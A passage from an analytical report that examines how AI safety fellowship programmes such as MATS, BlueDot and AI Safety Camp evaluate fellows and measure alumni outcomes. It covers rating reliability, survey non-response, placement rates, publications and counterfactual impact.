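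In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) estimated how much of the variation in managers' ratings came from the managers' performance and how much from the raters' own tendencies. They used two data sets, one of 2,350 managers and one of 2,142. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Having several raters for each manager and several scores from each rater allowed the researchers to separate the two sources of variation. The raters' tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one data set and 53% in the other. The managers' performance, overall and on the specific aspect, accounted for only 21% and 25%.

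These percentages don't transfer directly to MATS. The ratings were for managers' development in ordinary companies, and a mentor who works on a project with one or two fellows may know their work better than a colleague knows a manager's. Some of what looks like rater bias may also be information about the person being rated. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates rate people differently partly because each group has a different and perhaps equally valid view of the person's work. At MATS, a mentor who reads a fellow's code and one who only discusses ideas could rate the same fellow differently and both be right. Even so, a single mentor's rating could easily depend as much on the mentor as on the fellow, and MATS has not published the comparison that would show whether it does.

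### Research plans as a second opinion

MATS also has a judgement of each fellow that doesn't come from the mentor. Every fellow writes a research plan during the programme. In 2023 the plan had to describe a way AI could cause harm, explain how research might help and set out a project. One staff member and seven alumni graded the summer plans, which averaged 74 out of 100.

If mentors and graders both recognise good researchers, their scores should agree to some extent. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another part of the May 2026 analysis, reports correlations between the two scores of 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. (SRP and FRP are two versions of the research plan.) At 0.23, one score accounts for about 5% of the variance in the other. The author describes the agreement as declining, but each figure is based on fewer than 100 fellows, and differences of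 this size could easily be due to chance. MATS also changed the grading criteria between cohorts.

Weak agreement doesn't show which of the two scores is less accurate. The author still recommends mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure, and there is some reason to distrust the plans. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected their plans because they already had funding or didn't want an extension, and some mentors told fellows to put their research first. A fellow doing good work could therefore have received a low grade. Fellows also had to submit the plan halfway through the research phase, so it tested their ability to justify a project more than their ability to finish it.

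Noise in both scores would hide a real connection as well. Suppose that only a quarter of the variance in mentors' ratings reflects the fellow, as in the managers' data, and that half of the variance in plan grades does. Even if the two measured exactly the same ability, the correlation we could expect to see would be

√(0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35

so 0.23 would not be a bad result, though 0.06 still would be.

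Plan scores barely correlate with whether fellows later published anything. The correlation was 0.08 in cohort 7.0, −0.03 in 8.0 and 0.04 in 9.0. The 9.0 result means little because only about 12 of that cohort's 87 fellows had published by May 2026. The results for 7.0 and 8.0 are more discouraging because most of those fellows had published something.

### Why the averages hardly move

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, replied in an online discussion in late 2025 that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. He added that he had no plots prepared.

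The published averages don't show a consistent increase. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34 and then 7.16 in cohort 8.0, the latest that Kidd could have seen in full. The average rose to 7.52 in cohort 9.0, after his statement. The paper finds no clear improvement there, but chance alone would seldom produce a rise of 0.36 between groups of this size, and the share of fellows rated 8 or more rose from 25% to 40%. However, the form had changed. MATS calculated its own overall score for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 but not for 9.0, so the paper averages the four qualities instead. MATS's own scores for the two earlier cohorts averaged between 6.98 and 7.10, lower than the figures in the table, so a change of formula can move the average about as much as a new cohort does.

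Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind. The only comparable figures from before 6.0 are those for summer 2023, and the mean of the four qualities then was

(7.0 + 6.7 + 7.1 + 8.9) / 4 ≈ 7.4

which is higher than in any of the next three cohorts for which the table has ratings. The qualities were not quite the same, but this doesn't suggest a long rise either.

A better explanation is that Kidd meant only technical ability. If ratings for domain skill and research execution rose while those for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment fell, the average of all four could stay flat. Kidd and Habryka would then both have a point, since Habryka complained that recent fellows understood less about why AI might be dangerous. The strong first component doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the four scores correlate among fellows in the same cohort. The average for one score can still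 rise from cohort to cohort while the average for another falls. Publishing the four averages separately would settle the matter, and the analysis already used the data needed to calculate them.

Ratings can also change because the mentors giving them change. Only seven of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 had mentored for MATS before. Habryka suspected that ratings were rising because MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill and had become good at finding fellows who had it. Kidd replied that this was basically correct and that he saw it as a strength. If so, ratings could have risen without any change in the fellows' abilities, because more fellows were working for mentors who valued the skills they already had. The obvious check is whether mentors who took part in several cohorts gave higher ratings over time.

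Even that check would fail if mentors grade each fellow against the current cohort. A mentor who gives typical fellows a 7 and the best one a 9 will give much the same average every year, however good the fellows become. The definitions on the form are supposed to prevent this, but a 5 for technical skill meant an average researcher in the area, and that standard rises as the area attracts better people. Grading this way would explain the flat averages even if fellows had improved. It would also undermine the author's claim that applicant quality sets a ceiling on ratings.

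Mentors' ratings are an unreliable way to compare two programme formats. For example, if MATS shortened the programme from 12 weeks to 10 and the average rating stayed at 7.3, the shorter format might have been just as good, or mentors might have lowered their expectations because fellows had less time.

### Making the ratings more useful

The simplest improvement would be a second rater for some of the fellows. If s is the share of variance in one rating that reflects the fellow, and raters' errors are independent, then the share for the average of k raters is

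ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

If s is 0.25 with one rater, it would be 0.40 with two and 0.57 with four. MATS wouldn't need extra ratings for every fellow. Two ratings each for thirty or forty fellows would show roughly how much mentors agree. If each second rater judged several fellows, organisers could begin to tell whether a high rating reflects a generous mentor or a good fellow.

Finding the second rater is harder. Mentors are short of time, and a researcher who has never worked with a fellow can't say much about her motivation. The staff who coach fellows know them well, but asking them for ratings could make fellows less open with them, which is why MATS kept its coaches out of evaluation in 2023.

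Alumni could instead review the finished work, as they already do with research plans. Reviewers should not know who wrote a report or who supervised it, although in a small field they will sometimes guess. They would judge the project, including the mentor's ideas and any collaborators' work, so their reviews could supplement the mentor's rating but not replace it. These reviews would be most useful for comparing cohorts over time. If MATS mixed reports from earlier cohorts with new ones, the same reviewers would judge both together by the same standard, which has never been possible with mentors' ratings.

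The scales need definitions that mentors are likely to interpret the same way. Mentors may disagree about what "world class" means, but most would agree on whether a fellow found a serious error in her own results without help, or designed the main experiment herself. Before rating anyone, every mentor could score the same sample descriptions of a 5, a 7 and a 9, so that organisers could see who was unusually strict. MATS could also turn its question about what fellows could achieve into a forecast, by asking mentors for the probability that each fellow will have a first-author paper at a top conference within 18 months. Organisers could then compare the forecasts with what happened and learn whose judgement to trust.

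## Tracking where alumni go

To check mentors' forecasts, organisers have to find out what happened to the fellows afterwards. They can survey alumni or look them up on LinkedIn, personal websites and lists of publications. In a survey, organisers can ask about things that no website shows, such as whether an independent researcher has funding, but many alumni never answer. Looking people up covers those who ignore surveys, but organisers often have to decide from a job title and a few lines of text whether someone works on AI safety.

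MATS published its fullest account of its impact so far in 2024, and Kidd said in 2026 that it was working on an updated analysis. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, which aim to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the total for these two groups, 78%, first. One respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful.

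### What the silent alumni might be doing

If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. About 56 of the respondents had alignment jobs or did independent research. The share of all alumni doing such work was therefore between about 36% (56/157), if none of those who did not reply did it, and about 90% (141/157), if all of them did.

In general, if a fraction r of alumni reply and a fraction p of those are in the field, then

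rp ≤ true share ≤ rp + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, the share who did not reply, and does not depend on what the respondents answered. For alignment jobs alone, the limits are about 23% and 77%.

The extremes are unlikely, but the true share could still be well below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it. If the alumni who didn't respond did alignment work at half the respondents' rate, the overall share would be 57%.

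A response rate of 46% is not unusually low. Generation, a job-training charity that works in 17 countries, reports an average response rate of 48% for its annual alumni survey. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, only 24 of 249 alumni answered a question about whether the camp had brought them into alignment research. Four of the 24, or 17%, said it had been pivotal. Arb Research also calculated the share of all 249 alumni, assuming that nobody else would have said so, and got 1.6%. Readers can't do this calculation for most programmes, because only two of the 17 in the audit mentioned earlier published a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

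MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The May 2026 analysis of its records breaks down 106 of these replies by cohort but gives no response rate. Of the 106, 96 came from cohorts 5 to 8. MATS's publication records list 295 fellows in those cohorts, so about a third of them replied.

The careers data from this survey are hard to use. The percentages in the analysis imply that 101 of the 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. At least 81 people would have to be in both groups, which is hard to believe. But the written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more. Also, 33 respondents were in cohort 8, which took place in summer 2025. They were still at MATS or had only just finished, and some may have named MATS as their employer.

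The same survey is more informative about publications, because MATS also tracks those without relying on replies. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another part of the May 2026 analysis, reports the results of this tracking. It lists some fellows under separate cohort numbers such as 6.1, apparently because they stayed for the extension, but the table combines them with the rest of their cohort.

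| Cohort | Fellows tracked | Published, according to the tracker (May 2026) | Survey respondents | Published, according to respondents (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 51 | 65% | 10 | 100% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 75 | 76% | 23 | 74% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 73 | 77% | 30 | 73% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 96 | 59% | 33 | 36% |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 87 | 14% | – | – |

According to the analysis, the survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Cohort 5 fits that description, since all ten respondents had published. But respondents from cohorts 6 and 7 had published about as often as their cohorts as a whole, and the gap in cohort 8 probably exists because the survey came so early. The comparison is rough, because the tracker had several more months to pick up papers and the analysis counted blank survey answers as a no. Still, it gives some reason to think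 that respondents are not very different from other alumni, at least in whether they publish. Their careers could still differ, because a fellow can publish a paper and then take a job outside AI safety.

### Filling in the missing answers

The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps on AI safety, to publish an impact assessment in 2026. The assessment includes a response rate, an extrapolation from respondents to the alumni who did not answer, and the full cost of each outcome. The organisers chose their outcome measures before they sent the survey, so they could not look at the answers first and then pick the definition of success that gave the highest rate. Choosing the measures before the cohorts ran would have been better still.

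Every extrapolation depends on an assumption about the alumni who didn't respond. The most convenient one is that they resemble the respondents, which leaves the headline rate unchanged. Organisers can rely less on such assumptions by looking people up. Suppose MATS had searched for the 85 alumni who didn't respond, found 60 of them, and learned that 30 were in the field. That would leave 25 unknown and narrow the limits on the share in the field from 36–90% to 55–71%. MATS wrote in 2024 that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Its later headline figures may come from that work, but it has not explained how it produced them.

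### Who counts as an alumnus, and what counts as AI safety

Even if everyone replied, the rate would depend on definitions. In the 2024 survey, the largest difference came from whether independent research was counted. Some independent researchers have a grant and a clear project, while others are between jobs and would much prefer a salary. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Excluding all independent researchers would lower the rate from 78% to 49%, and counting only those with funding would put it in between.

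Some of the jobs MATS's respondents described are also hard to classify. One alumnus had returned to a doctorate and was trying to build it around an idea from the programme. Another was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. A third was working on a project at AI Safety Camp. If working on that project counts as a success for MATS, a person who moves from one fellowship to the next can count as a success for each without ever having a job in the field.

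It is also hard to decide how to count fellows who join a company's safety team. MATS explains that these fellows generally described their work as alignment or control, and that some also ticked capabilities. People who think any work at a frontier lab speeds up dangerous technology would count them differently.

A correction to the 2024 report shows how much a result can depend on who is included in the sample. MATS first reported that 7% of alumni, or five people, worked on capabilities. It then excluded two who had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24 and two who had not answered until September 2024, after it had closed the data. That left one of 72 respondents, or 1.4%. Adding the two late replies would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argues that this would be misleading because other alumni also replied late. That is a fair point, and the numbers are tiny, but a reader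 who saw only one of the three percentages would not know how easily it could change.

In the same report, 64% of alumni who had got past the first round of interviews for a job and gave details accepted an offer. Readers could easily mistake this for a placement rate, but only 54% of respondents had got past the first round. If those among them who gave no details did equally well, about 35% of all respondents had accepted a job this way.

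The 49% from the 2024 survey combines alumni who had left MATS about two years earlier with others who had left well under a year earlier. MATS also followed up with fellows from its spring 2024 extension after about five months, and 18 of them took part. Five months is long enough to find a job but too short to show whether people stay in the field. To compare two formats, an organiser would need to survey both groups at the same interval, say 12 months after each fellow's last day, because surveying everyone on the same date would favour the group that finished earlier.

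### Looking people up

BlueDot has published the clearest count of how many people in a cohort worked on AI safety before and after a course. It offered 342 people a place on its 2022 alignment course, and judged from their application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched alumni's LinkedIn pages, websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and also sent a survey. It concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37% of the 342, but the correct figure is 36%.

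The count includes everyone who received an offer, so losing touch with people who don't work in the field doesn't raise the rate. Anyone who ignored the survey and left no trace online presumably counts as not working in the field, which would make 123 too low.

Other features of the comparison could make the increase look larger than it was. The organisers judged people from their applications in 2022 and from whatever they could find in 2024, so the two counts rest on different evidence. An engineer who worked on the reliability of machine-learning systems in 2022 might not have called it AI safety until the term became more common. The organisers also had to judge people's motives, and they had a stake in the result. Someone who hadn't run the course could have classified a sample of profiles without knowing which year each description came from.

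BlueDot also describes the 123 as graduates of the course, but it did not reliably record attendance in 2022, so some of them may have come to only a session or two. The rise from 18 to 123 doesn't show how many would have entered the field without the course, particularly since 85 of the additional 105 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in it.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more programmes in less depth. Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows, 218 of them from MATS, across nine fellowships he chose because he thought they could lead directly to a job. The audit's date of January 2024 for Clay's work is almost certainly wrong, because MATS had admitted only about 220 people by then and Clay estimates that he found between a third and a half of all alumni. Late 2025 is more likely, since 218 is about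 half of the 446 fellows MATS was reporting by the time it recruited for summer 2026.

Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and then judged the profiles himself. He told a reader that he had no formal definition of AI safety work and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He describes the result as directional, and it is no stronger than that. Using LinkedIn probably also raises the rate, because alumni who have left the field have less reason to list the fellowship and may delete it from their profiles. If no alumni outside the dataset worked in the field, the true share would be 27–40%.

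Clay's figures for repeat fellowships are firmer, because a second fellowship either appears on a profile or doesn't. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 had done one after, so some had done both. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, 20.2% went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% at MATS. Clay found the overall rate surprising and the repetition somewhat inefficient. One reader disagreed, arguing that fellowships partly serve to fund career changes, and that some people need six months for this where others need three. Both could be right about different people, and the data don't show who chose a second fellowship and who took one because they couldn't find a job.

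The true figures are probably higher, because people are less likely to list a minor fellowship and because current fellows haven't yet had time to do another. Clay also found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR (a part-time research programme), nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. If someone takes ARENA's course, joins MATS and then gets a job, both programmes can include that job in their placement rates. Adding up each programme's placed alumni would therefore overstate how many people have entered the field.

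Another reader asked how many fellows now worked on capabilities at frontier labs. Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at these labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. That group could include lawyers and policy staff, so the share building more capable models may be smaller. But the estimate has the same gaps as the rest of the dataset.

Profiles also go out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists one former fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI but also says that she now works at Microsoft. The page names 27 of ERA's more than 200 fellows, along with their employers. ERA chose people who were working on risks from AI, so the list can't be used to calculate a placement rate. ERA wrote in 2023 that a similar collection was not meant as proof of impact.

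### Headline rates and where they appear

LASR Labs, a research programme that takes 12 to 16 fellows at a time, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a fellowship that places people in AI policy, told potential donors that its rate was 70% (58 of 83 alumni). According to the audit, these figures appear only in recruitment posts and a donation appeal, and neither organisation has published a retrospective or an impact report.

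| Figure | Share | Out of whom | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% | 72 respondents, from about 157 alumni | Alumni analysis |
| MATS, for summer 2026 | about 80% | Not given | Recruitment post |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 36% | All 342 people offered a place | Impact report |
| Clay, nine fellowships | about 80% | LinkedIn profiles he could find | Online forum |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Not given | Recruitment posts |
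| Talos | 70% | 83 alumni | Donation appeal |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the programmes. BlueDot's is the lowest, but BlueDot ran a part-time course open to most applicants and counted everyone it offered a place. LASR Labs admits a small group for full-time research, and "gone on to work" could include someone who left a safety job after six months. Talos at least gives both the number of successes and the number of alumni, so readers can see that four more people in work would add about five percentage points.

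Fellowships can also leave out details when they repeat a statistic. On an academic mailing list, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The restriction is sensible because it gives people at least a year to find work. In a recruitment post on an online forum, MATS applied the 80% to alumni in general, which includes everyone who finished in 2025.

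Kairos, which also runs AI safety programmes, is building a shared database of participants and job applicants, with their consent. If programmes used it to record the same outcomes at the same intervals, their placement rates would begin to be comparable.

### Papers and citations

Publications are easier to count than careers, and no one has to judge the author's motives, but the count depends even more on how much time has passed. The tracker recorded a publication rate of 14% for cohort 9 when its fellows had had only about six months to publish, while those in cohort 6 had had about two years. Organisers could compare cohorts properly by counting the papers each produced within a fixed period, such as 18 months.

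Fellowships would also have to decide what counts as a publication. In the 2024 survey, 68% of MATS respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, but the most common type was a post on LessWrong, an online forum with no formal peer review (45%). Such posts may be excellent, and much alignment research first appears there, but a conference paper has at least passed review by people who did not know the author.

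Co-authorship also inflates counts. The tracker credits 215 fellows from cohorts 5 to 9 with at least one publication, while MATS reported just over 150 papers in total for all its fellows when it recruited for summer 2026. The two counts may use different rules, but fellows often write papers together, and each co-author counts as having published. The tracker's figure therefore measures how many fellows took part in published research rather than how much research they produced.

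MATS also reports more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning 37 of its papers have at least 37 citations each. Unlike a count of papers, citations show that other researchers noticed the work. But an h-index never falls and tends to rise as a programme gets older and admits more people, so it can't show whether the latest cohort did better than the one before. Popular subjects also attract more citations than neglected ones, even when the neglected work matters more for safety. Some useful work, such as advising a government or doing security engineering inside a company, never produces a paper.

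Averages can also hide how uneven citations are. In the part of cohort 5 that the tracker lists as 5.0, 26 fellows averaged 41.7 citations, or about 1,080 in total, but 12 of them had published nothing. One or two papers could account for most of the total.

### When a few alumni matter most

The value of alumni's careers may be just as uneven. According to MATS, around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A placement rate counts a founder the same as an alumnus who takes a junior job, although the founder may create dozens of jobs and set the direction of other people's research. One person who has rated hundreds of applications for programmes such as ML4Good's expects the best three participants in a group of fifteen to have more impact than the other twelve combined. This is only an impression,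 and people tend to give founders credit for their staff's work. But it seems plausible, because new organisations and influential ideas appear to be rare and to have large effects.

A cohort with a higher placement rate can be less valuable if some outcomes are worth much more than others. For example, if an ordinary job in the field is worth one unit and a successful new organisation is worth 50, a cohort with 45 people in ordinary jobs produces 45 units. A cohort with 34 people in ordinary jobs and one successful founder produces 84, despite placing ten fewer people.

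Organisers can't reliably compare programme formats by counting founders, because there are too few of them. Suppose that one fellow in 50 founds a successful organisation, whatever the format. By chance alone, about 36% of cohorts of 50 would then have no founder, and about 26% would have two or more. An organiser who ran 12 weeks one year and 8 the next could easily see two founders come out of one cohort and none out of the other, even if the extra month made no difference.

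## Estimating what would have happened anyway

To estimate what fellows would have achieved without a programme, organisers mostly ask the fellows. AI Safety Camp instead paid a research firm to estimate this from the careers of the camp's alumni.

### Papers that might not exist

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and fewer than half replied. Of the 72 who did, 68% (about 49 people) had published something. MATS asked them how the programme had contributed, and 78% (about 38 people) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it.

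MATS added the two answers together and did not report how many people gave each. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not have happened, and "probably" means 75%. If q is the share of the 38 who said "probably", then

expected share due to MATS = 0.78 × [0.25(1 − q) + 0.75q]

The headline figure could mean that MATS was responsible for about 20% of these publications, if everyone said "possibly", or about 59%, if everyone said "probably". An even split gives 39%. If alumni meant 10% by "possibly" and 60% by "probably", the range would be 8% to 47%. MATS could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many alumni gave each answer.

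Even a precise answer would cover only one paper. A fellow who worked on a mentor's research agenda would almost certainly not have written that paper elsewhere, but he might have written a different one, and the mentor might have done some of the work alone. In winter 2023–24, 74% of mentors who answered a survey said that mentoring took time from projects they pursued outside MATS, and 95% said that one more fellow would have slowed their own work. To find what MATS added to the field's research, we would have to subtract both the fellow's alternative paper and the work the mentor left undone.

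Some alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These figures can't be added to the 78%, because alumni could apparently choose several answers. In reply to a similar question, one person who had organised two conferences said that probably no version of this would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up both by less than six months and by more than six months. The answers may have referred to different conferences.

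MATS also asked whether it had made anything worse. One alumnus thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

### What fellows would have done instead

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 fellows to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…" by choosing a category. Eight chose alignment research with a mentor. Of those eight, four were undergraduates and three were working towards graduate degrees. Many other fellows mentioned technical jobs outside safety, coursework or independent research.

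Asking fellows what they would have done that winter without the fellowship is better than asking the question about papers. Fellows answered before they had much reason to be grateful to the program, and most people know roughly what they would otherwise be doing next month. But the question covers only one winter, and a fellow who would have spent it on coursework might have found a job in AI safety by the following year.

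The question is also about a world without MATS, which differs from one in which MATS rejected the fellow. Without MATS, its mentors would have had more time, and some said they would have mentored for another programme. Constellation, an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, was running two such programmes that winter, so a fellow might have ended up with the same mentor. A rejected applicant doesn't get that chance, because the mentor is busy at MATS. The world without MATS matters to a funder deciding whether the programme should exist, while an applicant needs to know what happens if she is turned down.

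ARENA asks its fellows how long they would have needed to learn the material on their own. In its seventh round, in early 2026, the 29 fellows estimated an average of about 9.4 weeks for the four-week course. They thought the week on interpretability would have taken them 3.2 weeks and the week on reinforcement learning 3.0, but the optional week on fundamentals would have taken only 1.6. If they are right, the course saved them an average of about five weeks of study. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, so the saving could be larger, although gratitude could also have led the fellows to overestimate it.

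ARENA's question is based on the assumption that fellows would have finished the material without the program. In 2025, TARA, which runs a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne using ARENA's curriculum, asked participants how likely they would have been to finish the curriculum alone. The 19 people who completed the course, out of 21 who started, gave an average estimate of 41.8%, and nine of them said 30% or less.

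If we take these answers literally, about eight of the 19 would have finished alone. Crediting TARA with the other 11 presumably overstates its effect, because participants were estimating their chance of finishing a longer course than the one they had taken. TARA had left out reinforcement learning, since the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at its pace. Participants would presumably have given themselves a better chance of finishing just the chapters TARA covered.

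### Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp

Arb Research estimated that 5–10% of AI Safety Camp's participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. In January 2024, when it was close to shutting down for lack of money, AI Safety Camp told potential donors that preliminary results from the assessment it had commissioned showed one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

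Arb's evidence came from asking alumni about the camp and finding out what they had done since. It looked for people whose involvement in AI safety seemed to increase sharply after they took part. The cost then follows from a division:

cost per new researcher = funding per participant / share who became new researchers

If the lower cost corresponds to the higher share, the published ranges imply funding of about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so the uncertainty is mostly about the share. In Arb's survey, 17% of respondents called the camp pivotal, but they were only 1.6% of all alumni. The cost would be $7,000 to $9,000 with a share of 17% and $75,000 to $94,000 with a share of 1.6%.

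A sharp increase in involvement is weak evidence that the camp caused it. The method assumes that without the camp, the person would have remained about as involved as before. Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who may not have needed it to enter the field. People who have just decided to change careers are also especially likely to apply, so we should expect their involvement to rise whether or not they get in. The method can also miss real effects, because if the camp persuaded someone already active not to give up, their involvement would not increase.

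The cost includes only funding. The organisers were running the camp's ninth edition without funds, and participants give a lot of their own time. One former participant recalled spending about ten hours a week on a project, or roughly 120 hours over three months. At that rate, the 10 to 20 participants for each new researcher would spend 1,200 to 2,400 hours in total. Participants benefit from this time because they learn from the work and some discover that the field is not for them, but it is still part of what it takes to produce a researcher this way.

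### Who paid for the assessment, and what it left out

Some readers distrusted the assessment because the camp had paid Arb for it. One critic argued that people rarely strongly criticise whoever is paying them, even if they don't expect to be hired again. The organisers replied that they had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and were unlikely to keep paying Arb whatever it found. The main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, but a colleague of his had taken part in early editions. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, accepted that this was enough reason to treat the report with some scepticism.

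AI Safety Camp also includes two founders of Arb in its list of alumni careers, so Arb was evaluating a programme that counts Arb's existence among its results. Arb still published the 1.6% figure, the least flattering available. The conflict of interest could more easily have affected its judgement that 5–10% was the most reasonable estimate.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argued that evaluators should estimate the value of what alumni go on to produce instead of counting researchers, because a few people produce most of the valuable research. Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp, agreed in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that this mattered, and said some alumni had been very successful. She was less certain how successful they would have been without the camp, and had asked Arb to interview them about it.

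Counting new researchers also strongly favours cheap programmes. One alumnus guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. If that is true per participant, the camp would produce each new researcher for less than half of what MATS spends, even if none of MATS's fellows would have entered the field without it. But MATS could easily be more cost-effective if its fellows do much more valuable work.

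*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* tries to account for such differences by estimating the benefits of four kinds of student programme in "quality-adjusted research years", which give more weight to better research. Somebody has to choose the weights, however, and one reader who examined the model's code could not find the source of a tenfold difference that was supposed to be among the model's assumptions.

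Oliver Habryka didn't think the early camps' record was a reliable guide to the next one. He had considered the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and felt good about the fund's grants to the early camps. But he recommended against funding the camp because he thought the people leading its projects were markedly weaker than in earlier years. If he was right about the project leaders, a donor could have accepted Arb's estimate in full and still expected less from a new donation. AI Safety Camp did continue, and was still raising money in early 2026.

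### Bringing a career forward

Ryan Kidd argues that estimates like Arb's measure the wrong thing about MATS. He says its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and it doesn't need to be the only reason they are hired. MATS therefore chooses the strongest applicants it can find, even though many of them would probably have entered the field eventually. He adds that if these applicants had a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, they would presumably take it, since MATS pays less and has less prestige.

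That is good evidence that fellows expect MATS to be better than their other options. It doesn't show how much better, or whether the benefit goes to AI safety or mainly to the fellows' own careers.

We can compare creating a career with bringing one forward by counting years of work:

expected gain = (c × H) + (s × d)

Here c is the chance that the programme creates a career that would never have happened, and H is how many years that career would last. s is the chance that the programme speeds up a career that would have happened anyway, and d is how many years sooner that career starts. If careers last 20 years, a 5% chance of creating one is worth a year of work, while a 100% chance of starting one six months sooner is worth half a year.

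Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years. On that view, work done after it arrives may come too late to matter. If only the next four years count, the 5% chance is worth 0.2 years, while six months of acceleration is still worth 0.5 years. Someone who expects the field to need researchers for decades should care more about whether a fellow would ever have joined.

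Placement rates don't distinguish fellows who would never have entered the field without the programme from those who would have entered it later. Suppose a fellow gets a job six months after the programme and would otherwise have got one after 18 months. At 12 months she has a job that she would not yet have had without the programme, but by 24 months she would have had one either way, so a survey then would not show the extra year of work she has done. To measure how much sooner fellows start work, organisers need the date of each fellow's first job in the field and an estimate of when it would otherwise have come.

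There is little evidence of that kind. MATS's figures on speed are about publications, and the rest is mostly testimony from people whose projects succeeded. Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, thinks something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a project at AI Safety Camp, told the camp in January 2025 that without it, Gil would probably have started working full-time in the field at least a year later. Gil also thinks some European AI standards would have been much weaker without the camp.

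A fellowship also delays some fellows' entry into the field. Anyone who could have immediately started a suitable job loses 10 or 12 weeks by joining MATS, and considerably more by staying for an extension. Kidd is probably right that few people would turn down such a job. But someone who takes a second or third fellowship when already employable may enter the field later than if they had kept applying for jobs.

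### Whether someone else would have done the job

A programme can be the reason a fellow got a job without adding anyone to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, the fellow has only taken that person's place. This is called displacement, and we can adjust for it in two steps.

Suppose that 40 of a programme's 50 fellows work in AI safety a year later.

1. If 60% of the 40 would have got there anyway, the programme made the difference for 16.
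2. If employers would have filled 75% of those 16 jobs equally well with other people, the programme added 4 people to the field.

In general,

people added = people placed × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the share who would have got there anyway and b is the share of the remaining jobs that employers would have filled as well. In the example, the programme could truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80%, yet it added only 8% of its cohort to the field. The shares are invented, and the result is very sensitive to b. If employers would have filled only a quarter of the jobs equally well, the programme would have added 12 people.

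Fellows can roughly estimate a, but they rarely know who came second for their job. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published anything about b. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has come closest, noting 15 cases in which it helped an organisation hire someone the organisation was not otherwise considering. Without that help, the organisation might still have found another good candidate.

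The calculation treats each replacement as either as good as the fellow or no use. If the runner-up would have done 90% as much, hiring the fellow adds only a tenth of the fellow's work. The runner-up may also take another job in the field and displace someone else, who may do the same. If the person who finally ends up outside the field is much weaker than the runner-up, the field gains more than a comparison of the fellow and the runner-up would suggest.

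How much displacement to expect also depends on how a programme helps its fellows. New skills can make their work better, while a credential may only change which of two equally good candidates gets the job. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them in job applications, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning achievements and credentials that employers can easily recognise.

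### Helping employers and creating jobs

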